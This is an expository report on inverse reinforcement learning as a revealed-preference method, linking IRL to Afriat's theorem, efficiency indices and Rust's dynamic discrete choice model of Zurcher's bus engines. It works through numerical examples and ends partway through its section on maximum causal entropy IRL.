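# Inverse reinforcement learning as a revealed-preference method

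## What does it mean to infer preferences from choices?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer an agent's reward function, a numerical description of what it is pursuing, from its behaviour. The researcher has to assume a model of how the agent turns rewards into actions. Economists were working on much the same problem decades before IRL had a name. In revealed preference theory, they infer preferences from choices when the available options are known. In structural estimation, they assume a model of how preferences and beliefs generate behaviour, then estimate those preferences and beliefs.

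When a worker stays in her job despite an open offer from another firm, an observer cannot be sure that she prefers her current job. She may dislike it but be waiting for a promotion. She may expect the other firm to fold, or she may care little about either job and hate the upheaval of changing. Or she may not know about the offer because it went to a dead email address. Hausman (2023), in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, describes the general form of that last case, in which a person prefers x to y but chooses y because she falsely believes that x is not among her options.

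The same months of staying put fit all of these accounts, so an observer who picks one is relying on assumptions about what she knows, what she expects and how well she chooses. Researchers in the three traditions make different assumptions, partly because they want the preferences for different purposes.

### Three traditions

The economists who founded consumer theory in the 1870s took utility to be a felt quantity of pleasure. By the 1930s, most of their successors had dropped this idea and kept only rankings of better and worse. Paul Samuelson, in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), thought they had not gone far enough. He argued that once economists had discredited utility as a psychological concept, it could explain behaviour only circularly. For example, a worker stays in her job because staying has more utility for her, and the evidence that it has more utility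 is that she stays. Samuelson proposed to "start anew" and define preference through choice, with no mention of mental states (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006).

A demand for consistency replaced utility. Hands states the core idea in *The Road to Rationalization*: if a person chooses A when B is available, she will choose B only when A is not. So the worker who stayed in her job while the offer was open should not take the offer in a later month when she could still keep the old job on the same terms. An observer can check this without knowing anything about her mind. Afriat and others later worked out exactly when a record of purchases fits some utility function. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, describes revealed preference as a broad programme whose versions differ sharply. Most economists never followed Samuelson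 in dropping mental states altogether, and Samuelson himself may have changed his mind.

Structural estimation has a more practical aim: economists use it to forecast how people would respond to changes that nobody has yet tried, and to judge who would gain. In 1973 Daniel McFadden published a model of a person who chooses once from a finite list. The value of each option has a part that the observer can model and a part that only the chooser sees, so the observer can predict only probabilities. In 1987 John Rust extended this to people who choose repeatedly and look ahead, which gave economists the dynamic discrete choice model.

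Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields, describe how Gillingham and colleagues used inferred preferences to predict the effects of changing Denmark's tax on new cars, long among the highest in the world. The tax had hardly varied, so past data could not show directly what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then simulated the market under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

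Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) came out of the difficulty of specifying rewards. In reinforcement learning, a software agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward that its designer supplies. A designer can easily specify the reward for chess, such as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but nobody knows how to specify one for scrambling an egg. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) asked how to extract a reward function from behaviour that is already optimal. They noticed that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and they proposed rules of thumb for picking one.

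Inverse reinforcement learning was proposed for two reasons. One was scientific. If reinforcement learning is a good model of how people and animals learn, a biologist will want to know which reward a given animal is maximising. The other was to build agents that behave well in some domain by inferring the reward from an expert's demonstrations. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is of this second kind. Researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. It hardly matters for recommending routes whether the parameters correspond to anything in a driver's head, but that kind of correspondence matters a good deal to the biologist, and to an economist who wants to know whether people would be better off.

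### The job as a Markov decision process

IRL and dynamic discrete choice share one mathematical frame, the Markov decision process. It describes an agent who acts repeatedly in a world that is partly subject to chance. The worker's situation makes a small one, with invented numbers:

| State | Action | Reward this month | Next month's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior post, old firm | Stay | 1 | Senior post with probability 0.1, otherwise junior post |
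| Junior post, old firm | Move | 2 | New firm |
| Senior post, old firm | Stay | 4 | Senior post |
| New firm | Stay | 2 | New firm |

The states, written s, are the positions she can be in, and the actions, written a, are what she can do there. The reward function r(s,a) gives the immediate payoff of an action in a state; economists call it per-period utility. The transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) are the chances that an action in state s leads to each possible next state s′. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" means. So if her manager promised her something last spring and the promise still affects her chances, the promise has to be part of the state.

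The discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much next month counts relative to this one. Here it is 0.9 to keep the arithmetic easy, though a realistic monthly value would be much closer to 1. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, "always stay" and "move with probability one half" are both policies.

To find the best policy she has to weigh the present against the future. The state value V(s) is the total discounted reward she can expect from state s onwards if she acts as well as possible. It satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. In words, the value of a state is what the best available action yields, counting this month's reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action is likely to lead. In symbols:

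V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

The expression in square brackets is the action value Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The best action in each state is the one with the highest Q.

For the worker, the new firm is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 and so on, which adds up to 20, so moving has an action value of 20. The same kind of sum gives 40 for the senior post. The value of staying is harder to work out because the value of the junior post depends on itself, since she remains there if no promotion comes. One way to find it is to start with a guess and correct it repeatedly. If the guess for the junior post is 20, the right-hand side of the equation gives staying a value of 1 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 20), or 20.8. Using 20.8 as the next guess gives 21.4, and the figures settle at about 24.2. Because β is below 1, each pass shrinks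 the remaining error, so the procedure reaches the same answer from any starting guess.

The worker stays because the discounted value of staying is 24.2 and that of leaving is 20, even though a month in her current job is worth half as much to her as a month at the new firm. A less patient worker, with a discount factor of 0.8, would leave.

Suppose a colleague has no prospect of promotion but likes the junior post, which gives him a monthly reward of 3. Staying is worth 30 to him, so he stays too. A third worker has the same tastes as the first and also believes she has a one-in-ten chance of promotion, but the firm has quietly stopped promoting anyone. Staying for good is actually worth 10 to her, half of what she could get across town, but she stays until she finds out. Until someone is promoted, an observer who has only a list of who stayed cannot tell the three workers apart.

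In this framework, reinforcement learning derives a policy from rewards, transition probabilities and a discount factor. IRL and structural estimation infer the rewards from the policy, and the example of the three workers shows why the policy alone is not enough to do this.

A strict maximiser with a single best action takes it every time, but two real workers in what looks like the same state often act differently. Researchers therefore model choice as probabilistic, most often with the softmax rule, which makes actions with higher Q more likely but not certain.

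### Ordinal and cardinal utility

*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) treats IRL as the task of finding out whether a decision maker prefers some events to others "and if so, by how much", which requires more than a ranking.

Ordinal utility records only an alternative's place in a ranking. Hausman gives the example of Jill, who lists alternatives on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and ties on the same row. Any numbering of the rows that increases up the page is an ordinal utility function for Jill, so three rows could be numbered 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 900. On a cardinal scale, such as temperature, the relative sizes of the gaps are also meaningful, and only the zero and the unit are conventional.

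The worker's decision depends on the gaps between rewards, which play no part in Samuelson's consistency condition. If only the monthly reward of the senior post falls, from 4 to 2.5, her ranking of the three posts stays the same: senior, new firm, junior. But holding out for promotion is now worth only about 17, so she moves. If every reward in the table is instead multiplied by ten, or increased by five, she behaves as she did at the start. An IRL researcher who reports rewards for a problem like hers is therefore making a cardinal claim, and needs data or assumptions strong enough to support it.

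A cardinal scale of utility does not require a return to the 1870s view of utility as pleasure. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to build one from preferences between gambles alone. If someone is indifferent between a middling outcome for sure and an even chance of the best or the worst outcome, the middling one lies halfway between the other two on her scale. The worker who waits for promotion takes a gamble of this sort every month, so her choice depends on how far apart the outcomes are on her scale.

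### Predicting behaviour and explaining it

An observer who only wants a forecast does not need to infer rewards. The observer can count how often workers in a given position stay and project that frequency forward. Economists call this kind of model reduced-form. Its counterpart in machine learning is imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert's pattern of actions without any hypothesis about their purpose. Rawat and Rust note that neither approach requires assuming the person is rational.

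The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose the old firm announces that it is abolishing the senior post. For the worker who was waiting for it, the action value of staying drops from 24.2 to 19 (one more month in her old job, then the move), so she leaves. Her colleague who likes the junior post stays. Choice frequencies could not have distinguished the two workers before the announcement because their records were identical, although a correct account of their rewards would have. Reduced-form forecasts can remain accurate after a change if the past contains enough similar changes to learn from, but in Denmark it did not.

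This also bears on Samuelson's complaint about circularity. Hausman concedes that if economists could say nothing about where preferences come from, every explanation would reduce to "the agent preferred A to the alternatives", which is trivial. The explanation gains content when a preference between actions follows from beliefs about their consequences and preferences among those consequences. This is the case in a Markov decision process, where Q is calculated from r, p and β, so news about promotions changes Q but not r. But a good fit to past behaviour does not establish that an estimated r is the right one, as the example of the three workers shows.

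### Two meanings of "preference"

So far this report has used "preference" for both a comparative evaluation and a ranking for choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the word can mean either in ordinary speech, and people usually don't need to say which they mean.

A choice disposition is a tendency to choose one option over another under specified conditions. The definition includes the conditions because the same person may have a different tendency when they change. An evaluative ranking is a person's judgement of which alternatives are better, all things considered. It can include alternatives the person cannot choose between. Hausman gives the example of someone who prefers that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico.

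Suppose a man is in bed at midnight with his phone in reach, and on most nights he scrolls until one. Whether asked at midnight or at breakfast, he sincerely says that sleep would be better, even counting the pleasure of scrolling. His choice disposition, at that hour and with the phone at hand, favours the phone, but his evaluative ranking puts sleep first. If a researcher fits a reward function to a month of his nights, assuming that he usually picks what has the higher value for him, the function will assign scrolling a higher reward than sleep. This accurately describes what he tends to do at midnight but reverses his own ranking. Philosophers of economics still dispute whether economists mean choice dispositions or evaluative rankings when they write "preference".

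## When do choices fit any utility function at all?

IRL researchers usually assume that some reward function explains the behaviour they observe, and try to infer it. Economists in the revealed preference tradition first test whether such a function exists. For consumer purchases, they need only a list of what a person bought and at what prices, and the assumption that she prefers more to less.

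### The axioms of revealed preference

Suppose Ruth and Omar each have 10 to spend on apples and pears on Monday, and another 10 on Friday. On Monday an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 2, and on Friday the prices are swapped. The bundle (2,4) means two apples and four pears.

| Shopper | Buys on Monday | Buys on Friday | Monday cost of the Friday bundle | Friday cost of the Monday bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
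| Ruth | (2,4) | (4,2) | 8 | 8 |
| Omar | (6,2) | (2,6) | 14 | 14 |

On Monday Ruth bought (2,4), though she could have bought (4,2) and had 2 left over. On Friday she bought (4,2), though she could have bought (2,4) and had 2 left over. Her choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), Samuelson's consistency condition applied to budgets. Under WARP, someone who buys a bundle x when she could afford a different bundle y never buys y when she can afford x. Omar changes his mix just as sharply but doesn't violate WARP, because on each day he couldn't afford the bundle he bought on the other.

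WARP compares purchases two at a time, so it can miss a cycle. Suppose Lena has 2 to spend each day on a single piece of fruit. She buys an apple for 2 when pears cost 1 and plums 3, a pear for 2 when plums cost 1 and apples 3, and a plum for 2 when apples cost 1 and pears 3. No two of these purchases conflict. But she has picked an apple over a pear, a pear over a plum and a plum over an apple, and no utility function can rank the three that way.

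The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) covers cycles of any length. A bundle x is directly revealed preferred to y if the person bought x when y cost no more. It is revealed preferred to y if a chain of such comparisons leads from x to y. GARP requires that whenever x is revealed preferred to y, x was not strictly cheaper than y when the person bought y. Unlike WARP, GARP allows a person who likes two bundles equally to buy one today and the other tomorrow at the same prices.

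### Afriat's theorem

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function fits it, meaning that, by that function, every purchase was the best the person could afford. The theorem assumes that the person prefers more to less. Without this assumption, a constant utility function would fit every record, because a person indifferent to everything could buy anything.

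Afriat also turned the question into arithmetic. Write pₜ for the prices on occasion t, xₜ for the bundle bought, and pₜ·x for what a bundle x costs at those prices. The record satisfies GARP exactly when there are numbers uₜ, and positive numbers λₜ, such that for every pair of occasions s and t:

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and λₜ is the utility of one more unit of money on that occasion. The utility of xₛ can exceed that of xₜ by at most the extra money xₛ would have cost on occasion t, multiplied by λₜ. If xₛ would have cost less than xₜ, its utility must be lower.

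For Ruth, the inequalities require the utility of Friday's bundle to be lower than that of Monday's by at least twice Monday's λ, and the utility of Monday's bundle to be lower than that of Friday's by at least twice Friday's λ. These requirements cannot both hold. For Omar, the utility of each bundle may exceed that of the other by up to 4λ, so setting both utilities to 10 and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequalities.

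A solution to the inequalities gives a utility function directly:

U(x) = minₜ [ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) ]

With Omar's numbers, the utility of a apples and b pears is the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b, the bundle's costs at Monday's and Friday's prices. Every bundle he could afford on Monday cost at most 10 at Monday's prices, so its utility was at most 10. Since (6,2) has a utility of 10, no bundle he could afford that day had a higher utility. The same reasoning applies to (2,6) on Friday.

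It is less obvious that GARP guarantees a solution. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) gives a short proof for records without exact ties in cost. If the record satisfies GARP, then on at least one occasion the person could afford none of the other bundles in the record. Otherwise, each bundle would have been chosen over another that she could afford, and following these choices through a finite record would eventually lead back to an earlier bundle, forming a cycle that GARP forbids. One can set that occasion aside, solve the inequalities for the rest, and then bring it back with a utility low enough to satisfy the inequalities from the other purchases and a λ high enough to satisfy the remaining ones. Such a λ always exists because every other bundle cost more on that occasion. In practice, a computer solves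 the N² inequalities for N purchases by linear programming.

### A set of rankings

The inequalities usually have many solutions. Omar's also hold with a utility of 10 for Monday's bundle and 13 for Friday's, or the other way round. So his purchases fit a preference for (2,6), a preference for (6,2) or indifference, which is reasonable, since he never had to choose between them. The method therefore returns a set of utility functions, and these are only ordinal, so they could not settle a decision like the worker's about promotion. The fitted function's concave shape isn't evidence of diminishing returns, because any finite record that fits a utility function of the kind Afriat allowed also fits a concave one.

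Because so many functions fit the same record, Krishnamurthy argues that a single best estimate is useless and that the analyst should work with the whole set. The set can still yield predictions. Suppose apples and pears both cost 1, and Omar has 8 to spend. If his tastes haven't changed and he spends it all, he will buy between two and six apples. He won't buy seven apples and one pear, for instance, because he could have bought that bundle for 9 on Monday but spent 10 on (6,2) instead, and (6,2) now costs only 8.

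The theorem does not account for noise, beliefs or planning, because it treats each purchase as an exact, informed choice unaffected by other purchases. Ruth would fail in the same way if she had misread a price label on Monday, or if she had bought fewer pears on Friday because she had some left.

### Measuring a violation

Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index, measures how close a record of choices is to being consistent. An analyst counts a chosen bundle as revealed preferred to another only if the other cost no more than a fraction e of what the person spent. The index is the largest e at which the record has no contradictions. Ruth spent 10 each time and passed over a bundle that cost 8, so her index is 0.8, while Omar's is 1.

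Economists interpret the shortfall as waste. On Monday Ruth could have bought (4,2), which she chose over (2,4) on Friday, and kept 2 of her 10. Calling it waste assumes that her tastes stayed the same all week.

The worst contradiction in a record determines its score on Afriat's index, so one slip can lower the score of a long, otherwise consistent record. Krishnamurthy describes alternatives, including the Houtman–Maks index, which is the largest share of purchases that are consistent with one another. A shopper with one inconsistent purchase in 25 scores 0.96 on it, however costly the mistake. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that Afriat's index can also give a perfect score of 1 to a record that violates GARP, if a comparison rests on two bundles that cost exactly the same. Such ties are extremely rare when prices are drawn at random.

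### Why the budgets have to vary

Two budgets make a weak test. Ruth contradicts herself only if she buys fewer than 3⅓ apples on Monday and fewer than 3⅓ pears on Friday. A person who picked a point at random on each budget line would pass eight times in nine. If her income changed but prices did not, she could not fail, because any bundle that uses up the larger budget is unaffordable on the smaller one.

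The test is more demanding when one utility function must fit the choices from many budgets that cross. Without some such restriction, any choices would pass. For example, a reward function that can take any value for each state and action fits every softmax policy.

For *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave 1,182 members of a Dutch survey panel 25 budgets each. In each round, the participant divided tokens between a blue and a red account, and chance decided which account paid out. A computer drew each budget line at random, so the rate at which people could trade one account for the other changed from round to round.

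The average efficiency index was 0.881 and the median 0.930, according to figures that Silverman (2015), one of the team, presented at a conference. The top quarter of participants scored 0.998 or more, so their choices were almost perfectly consistent. The bottom quarter, which would include Ruth, scored 0.808 or less, and the bottom tenth scored 0.676 or less. It seems that most people come close to maximising some utility function in this task, but a large minority do not.

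A one-standard-deviation increase in the score was also associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, and Choi and colleagues found much the same after allowing for income, education, family structure, risk tolerance and personality. This suggests that the scores are not only noise, though it does not establish that consistency makes people richer.

Choices in real shopping look much less consistent. In *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, Crawford and Pless (2026) studied 1,664 Danish households that scanned the barcodes of their purchases throughout 2015. They estimated the average cost of inconsistent choices at about half of the day-to-day budget. They kept every product and every day separate, whereas earlier researchers had merged such data into monthly totals for broad groups of goods, which requires further assumptions about tastes.

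Danes may really waste half of their grocery money, but the test's assumptions fit households badly. One member scans the food that everyone eats, and a family that buys a large bag of rice on Monday and none on Tuesday may have the same preferences on both days. Crawford and Pless reply that if the inefficiency were merely an artefact of such detailed data, it would not vary with people's feelings. It does vary, since people who reported stress or anxiety chose more consistently than others in similar material circumstances. That is decent evidence that the scores reflect something about the people, but not that the whole half is waste, because sharing and storage could still account for much of every household's score.

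Krishnamurthy describes a version of Afriat's test for groups, in which several people with their own utility functions share a budget efficiently. Choices that fail the test for a single person can pass the group version. For example, if Ruth bought for herself on Monday and for her flatmate on Friday, her purchases don't show that either of them has inconsistent preferences.

### Afriat's theorem as inverse reinforcement learning

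Krishnamurthy and his co-authors have applied the theorem beyond consumer purchases, as a form of IRL. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley et al., 2020) considers a drone tracked by an enemy radar. The drone's operators want to know whether the radar adjusts its signal to maximise something, and if so what. The drone's manoeuvres correspond to prices, the radar's responses to quantities bought, and a limit on the radar's precision to the budget. Because the operators choose the manoeuvres, they can create as many crossing budgets as they need.

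The operators observe the radar's responses imperfectly, so even a perfect maximiser may appear to violate GARP. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore add a statistical test, which finds the smallest relaxation that makes Afriat's inequalities solvable and compares it with what measurement error alone could produce. If the operators know how the errors are distributed, the test keeps the risk of wrongly rejecting a true maximiser below a chosen level. The method allows for measurement error but still assumes that the radar chooses perfectly, so it is a poor model of a person who sometimes picks the worse option.

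Krishnamurthy and colleagues call revealed preference more general than IRL because it tests whether a utility function exists before estimating one, whereas Ng and Russell assumed that behaviour was optimal. They are right about that difference, but the two methods answer different questions and neither is more general than the other. Afriat's test needs a known budget for every choice and does not include transition probabilities or future periods, so it could not represent a worker who accepts a low reward this month for a chance of promotion.

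### Allowing for limited attention

Economists who study rational inattention drop Afriat's assumption that a shopper knows exactly what she is choosing between. They suppose that attention takes effort, so a person decides how closely to look and then does what seems best given what she noticed. The observer knows the true state of the world and sees the action, but not what the person noticed.

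Suppose a woman glances out of the window each morning and decides whether to take an umbrella. If she is rationally inattentive, her behaviour must meet two conditions. The first, which economists call "no improving action switches", is that taking the umbrella must be at least as good for her as leaving it, given how often it rains on the days she takes it, and the reverse must hold for the days she leaves it. The second, "no improving attention cycles", is that she couldn't do better by swapping how she pays attention in different situations. She would violate it if she studied the sky before a walk to the car but barely looked before an hour on foot. Behaviour that meets both conditions fits some combination of a utility function and a cost of attention, and the analyst can solve for them.

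In *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (2019), Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak ran this test on about 140,000 videos posted between 2007 and 2015. They treated the users who responded to each category of video, such as gaming or news, as a single agent. The state was whether a video had more than 10,000 views after a day. The action was one of six combinations of comment count (low or high) and balance of likes over dislikes (negative, neutral or positive).

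When Hoiles and colleagues tested the 18 categories in pairs, ten passed, and those ten contained 90 per cent of the videos. This result depends heavily on leaving the form of the attention cost unrestricted. Only two passed when they required the cost to follow Shannon's measure of information, the standard choice in this field. All 18 passed when they dropped the attention condition.

Hoiles and colleagues conclude that commenting in all 18 categories is approximately rational, because the failures were narrow. On average, relaxing the conditions by 0.12 per cent of the overall size of the fitted utilities turned a failure into a pass. But the passes were also narrow, with an average margin of only 0.7 per cent on the same measure.

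They also report predicting behaviour on new videos with 83 per cent accuracy, counting a prediction as accurate if it was within two steps of the observed code on the six-point list. The prediction was exactly right in 28 per cent of cases. Across the 18 cases in their results table, always guessing code 3 would have come within two steps in 15, the same 83 per cent, and always guessing code 4 would have done so in 17. Adding the attention condition reduced the mean squared error from 3.85 to 2.45, but the predictions give little reason to think that the fitted utilities describe what commenters want.

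A constant utility function is a problem here too. Krishnamurthy points out that it satisfies both conditions if the attention cost is zero, so an analyst has to require the inequalities to hold by some margin. Even if the data clearly passed, it would be uncertain whose utility function they fit, since each "agent" was a crowd whose members changed from video to video.

### What a pass shows

Choi and colleagues treat consistency as a criterion of good decision-making because, they argue, good decisions maximise some utility function. But consistent decisions are not necessarily good. A standing order to spend half the budget on apples and half on pears would get a perfect consistency score of 1 at any prices, because it happens to maximise the number of apples times the number of pears. OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in 2023 tests with budgets for risk, time, social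 preferences and food, higher than people in comparable experiments. Andrews, who reports that result, recommends such tests for AI systems but stresses that a perfectly coherent system may have a terrible objective.

People can also be consistently mistaken. Suppose a man wants only to get rid of his headaches and falsely believes that a branded painkiller is stronger than the generic one with the same ingredient. He buys the brand whenever it costs less than twice as much as the generic, and the generic otherwise. His purchases may never violate GARP, and every utility function that fits them will value the brand more highly, although both work equally well for him.

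If the budgets crossed often enough, a pass makes it unlikely that the person chose at random or that her priorities shifted from one purchase to the next. But the priorities may be someone else's. A woman who does her father's weekly shopping from his list will pass if his tastes are stable, and her receipts would look the same if she had bought the same food for herself.

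## Are inverse reinforcement learning and structural estimation the same method?

Afriat's test leaves out noise and planning. Economists who want to include them estimate a full model of the decision, and IRL researchers derived the same equations in a different way. With suitable normalisations, the two fields' models predict the same behaviour. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the best-known estimators from the two fields also solve the same problem. But the two fields explain the randomness in people's choices differently, which affects what the estimated rewards mean.

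### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Harold Zurcher managed maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, he chose whether to keep each bus's engine and do routine maintenance or replace it with a rebuilt one. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) asked which costs would make Zurcher's decisions optimal.

Zurcher gave Rust the odometer readings and maintenance diaries of 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust fitted his model to 104 of them, on which Zurcher had replaced 60 engines. The model's state is the mileage since the last engine replacement. If Zurcher keeps an engine, he pays a running cost that rises with mileage. If he replaces it, he pays a fixed cost and the mileage returns to zero. The reward is the negative of these costs. Running costs include fuel, repairs and what Zurcher thought breakdowns cost in lost goodwill. Rust had no record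 of breakdowns, so he could estimate only the total running cost.

| | Buses from 1979–83 | Buses from 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Engines replaced | 27 | 33 |
| Average mileage at replacement | 199,733 | 257,336 |
| Actual cost of a replacement | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Estimated cost of a replacement, in model units | 11.73 | 10.08 |
| Estimated rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles, in model units | 0.0048 | 0.0023 |
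| The same rise in dollars | $3.91 | $1.71 |
| The rise in dollars if Zurcher ignored the future | $126 | $70 |

The records contained a puzzle. Zurcher replaced engines about 57,600 miles earlier on the newer buses, although each replacement cost him more. Rust's estimates explain this by a running cost that rises more than twice as fast on the newer buses. The model gives costs in units of its own, and Rust used the actual price of a replacement to convert them into dollars. (His text gives $3.75 for the newer buses, but his estimates imply $3.91.)

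Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead at all. A manager with a discount factor of 0 would replace an engine only when doing so paid for itself within the month. Such a model fits Zurcher's decisions only if running costs rise so steeply that a newer bus with 300,000 miles on its engine costs about $7,500 a month more to run than one with a fresh engine, which Rust considered implausible. A discount factor of 0.9999 also fitted the data better, though the evidence within each group of buses is modest, with p-values of 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.053 for the older ones. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, reprocessed the raw data for the older buses and got 0.078. A fuller version of the paper repeated all six of Rust's main tests and found essentially the same p-values.

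Even in this founding study, Rust chose the final model partly on the basis of what Zurcher told him. Few engines lasted to very high mileage, so the decisions gave little evidence of how running costs behave there, and statistical tests rejected none of the cost curves Rust tried. He therefore asked Zurcher which of the implied replacement patterns looked most like his own practice. Zurcher picked the ones in which the monthly chance of replacement levels off at 7 or 8 per cent after 350,000 miles, and Rust preferred the cost curves that produced them.

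### The softmax rule from hidden payoffs

If mileage were all that mattered, an optimal manager would replace every engine of the same type at the same mileage. On the 1975 buses alone, Zurcher replaced engines at between 121,300 and 387,300 miles. Economists often handle this kind of mismatch by adding an error term to the predicted action. Rust objected that this is inconsistent with the theory's assumption that the manager optimises, because the error term implies that he randomly fails to.

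Rust instead assumed that Zurcher saw things that were missing from the records. A driver might report that an old engine was running smoothly, or all the service bays might be full. The term ε(a) is the part of the payoff from action a that depends on this unrecorded information. Zurcher knows ε(a) for both actions before he decides, and he picks the action with the higher Q(s,a) + ε(a). He never randomises, but his choices look random to anyone who sees only the odometer.

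To get a formula, Rust assumed that each ε(a) is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right. The chance that a draw falls below x is exp(−exp(−(x − m))), where m sets the location. Setting m to about −0.577 makes the average draw zero.

The best total payoff falls below x only if every action's total does, so the chance of this is the product of the separate chances:

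Πₐ exp(−exp(−(x − m − Q(s,a)))) = exp(−exp(−(x − m)) × Σₐ exp Q(s,a))

This is another Gumbel distribution, shifted to the right by log Σₐ exp Q(s,a). Since the hidden payoffs average zero, that shift is also the average value of the best option:

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

To find the probability of action a, take the density of its total payoff at x, multiply by the chance that every other total falls below x, and add up over all x. With S for Σ exp Q(s,·) and u for exp(−(x − m)), the sum becomes the integral of exp(Q(s,a)) × exp(−uS) over all positive u, which gives the softmax rule:

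π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σₐ′ exp Q(s,a′)

Rust made one more assumption, that the hidden payoffs are fresh each month and have no effect on the next state. The value of arriving in s′ is then just V(s′), and the action values satisfy what researchers call the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) log Σₐ′ exp Q(s′,a′)

The only change from the ordinary Bellman equation is that log Σ exp replaces the maximum. When there is more than one action, log Σ exp is always larger than the maximum, because a person who sees the hidden payoffs before choosing can sometimes do better by picking an action other than the one that is best on average.

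In the ordinary model, staying is worth 24.21 to the worker waiting for promotion and moving is worth 20, so she always stays. With hidden payoffs, staying is worth 24.27, slightly more than before because she can still leave in a month when leaving looks unusually good. The softmax rule then gives a 1.4 per cent chance that she leaves in any given month. This chance depends on the size of her rewards relative to the hidden payoffs. Multiplying all her rewards by ten, which made no difference to a strict maximiser, would therefore reduce it to practically nothing.

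### The softmax rule from a bonus for randomness

IRL researchers usually derive the same rule without hidden payoffs. They assume the agent chooses a probability for each action and receives a bonus for randomness, measured by entropy, −Σₐ q(a) log q(a), where q(a) is the probability of action a. Entropy is zero when the agent always takes the same action and about 0.69 when it chooses between two actions with equal probability.

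In state s, the agent picks the probabilities that maximise

Σₐ q(a) Q(s,a) − Σₐ q(a) log q(a)

If the agent moves a small amount of probability from action a to action b, the total changes in proportion to [Q(s,b) − log q(b)] − [Q(s,a) − log q(a)]. At the maximum, no such move increases the total, so Q(s,a) − log q(a) must equal the same number c for every action. Then q(a) = exp(Q(s,a) − c), and since the probabilities add up to 1, c must be log Σₐ exp Q(s,a). This is the softmax rule again. Substituting it into the total gives a maximum of c, so V(s) and the soft Bellman equation are also the same as before.

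Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, states the result as a theorem about two agents with the same states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution, rewards and discount factor β. One agent also receives independent Gumbel payoffs with mean zero and unit scale, and the other receives an entropy bonus with a weight of 1. Both agents then have the same Q and the same policy, and their records of states and actions have the same distribution. Beyond the two derivations, the proof only needs to show that the soft Bellman equation has a single bounded solution, which both agents must then share. This holds because each application of the equation shrinks any error by the factor β, as it does for the ordinary Bellman equation.

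The normalisations are mostly for convenience. If the hidden payoffs had a nonzero mean, every Q would shift by the same constant and the policy would not change. If their scale were σ instead of 1, the matching entropy bonus would have weight σ. The Gumbel shape does matter, because other distributions, such as the normal, do not lead to the softmax rule.

When today's action has no effect on tomorrow's state, future rewards add the same amount to the value of every action and cancel out. The model then reduces to McFadden's model of a single choice, as Rust points out. AI developers use this static version when they train reward models on pairwise comparisons. A person picks the better of two responses, and the developers assume that the probability of picking the first is exp r₁ / (exp r₁ + exp r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the responses' scores. A response that scores one unit higher than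 the other should be picked about 73 per cent of the time.

### Matching features and maximising likelihood

Two fields that share a model of behaviour could still estimate its rewards differently. Economists usually use maximum likelihood, choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues proposed maximum causal entropy IRL, which starts from a different principle.

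Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s,a) = θ₁f₁(s,a) + θ₂f₂(s,a) + …. If running costs rise linearly with mileage, Zurcher's problem has two features: the engine's mileage when he keeps it, and an indicator that equals 1 when he replaces it. The first weight is minus the amount each mile adds to the running cost, and the second is minus the cost of a replacement.

Under maximum causal entropy, the analyst adds up each feature along the recorded paths, discounting later months. Many policies would produce the same expected totals, so the analyst picks the most random of them to avoid assuming more structure in the behaviour than the totals require. "Causal" means that only the randomness of the agent's own choices counts. A 2008 version also counted the randomness of the world, which made it favour risky actions.

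The standard way to solve such a problem is to give each feature fᵢ a weight θᵢ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximise entropy plus the weighted sum of the feature totals. If we treat the multipliers as reward weights, this is the entropy-bonus problem from before, so its solution is the softmax policy for the reward θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + ⋯.

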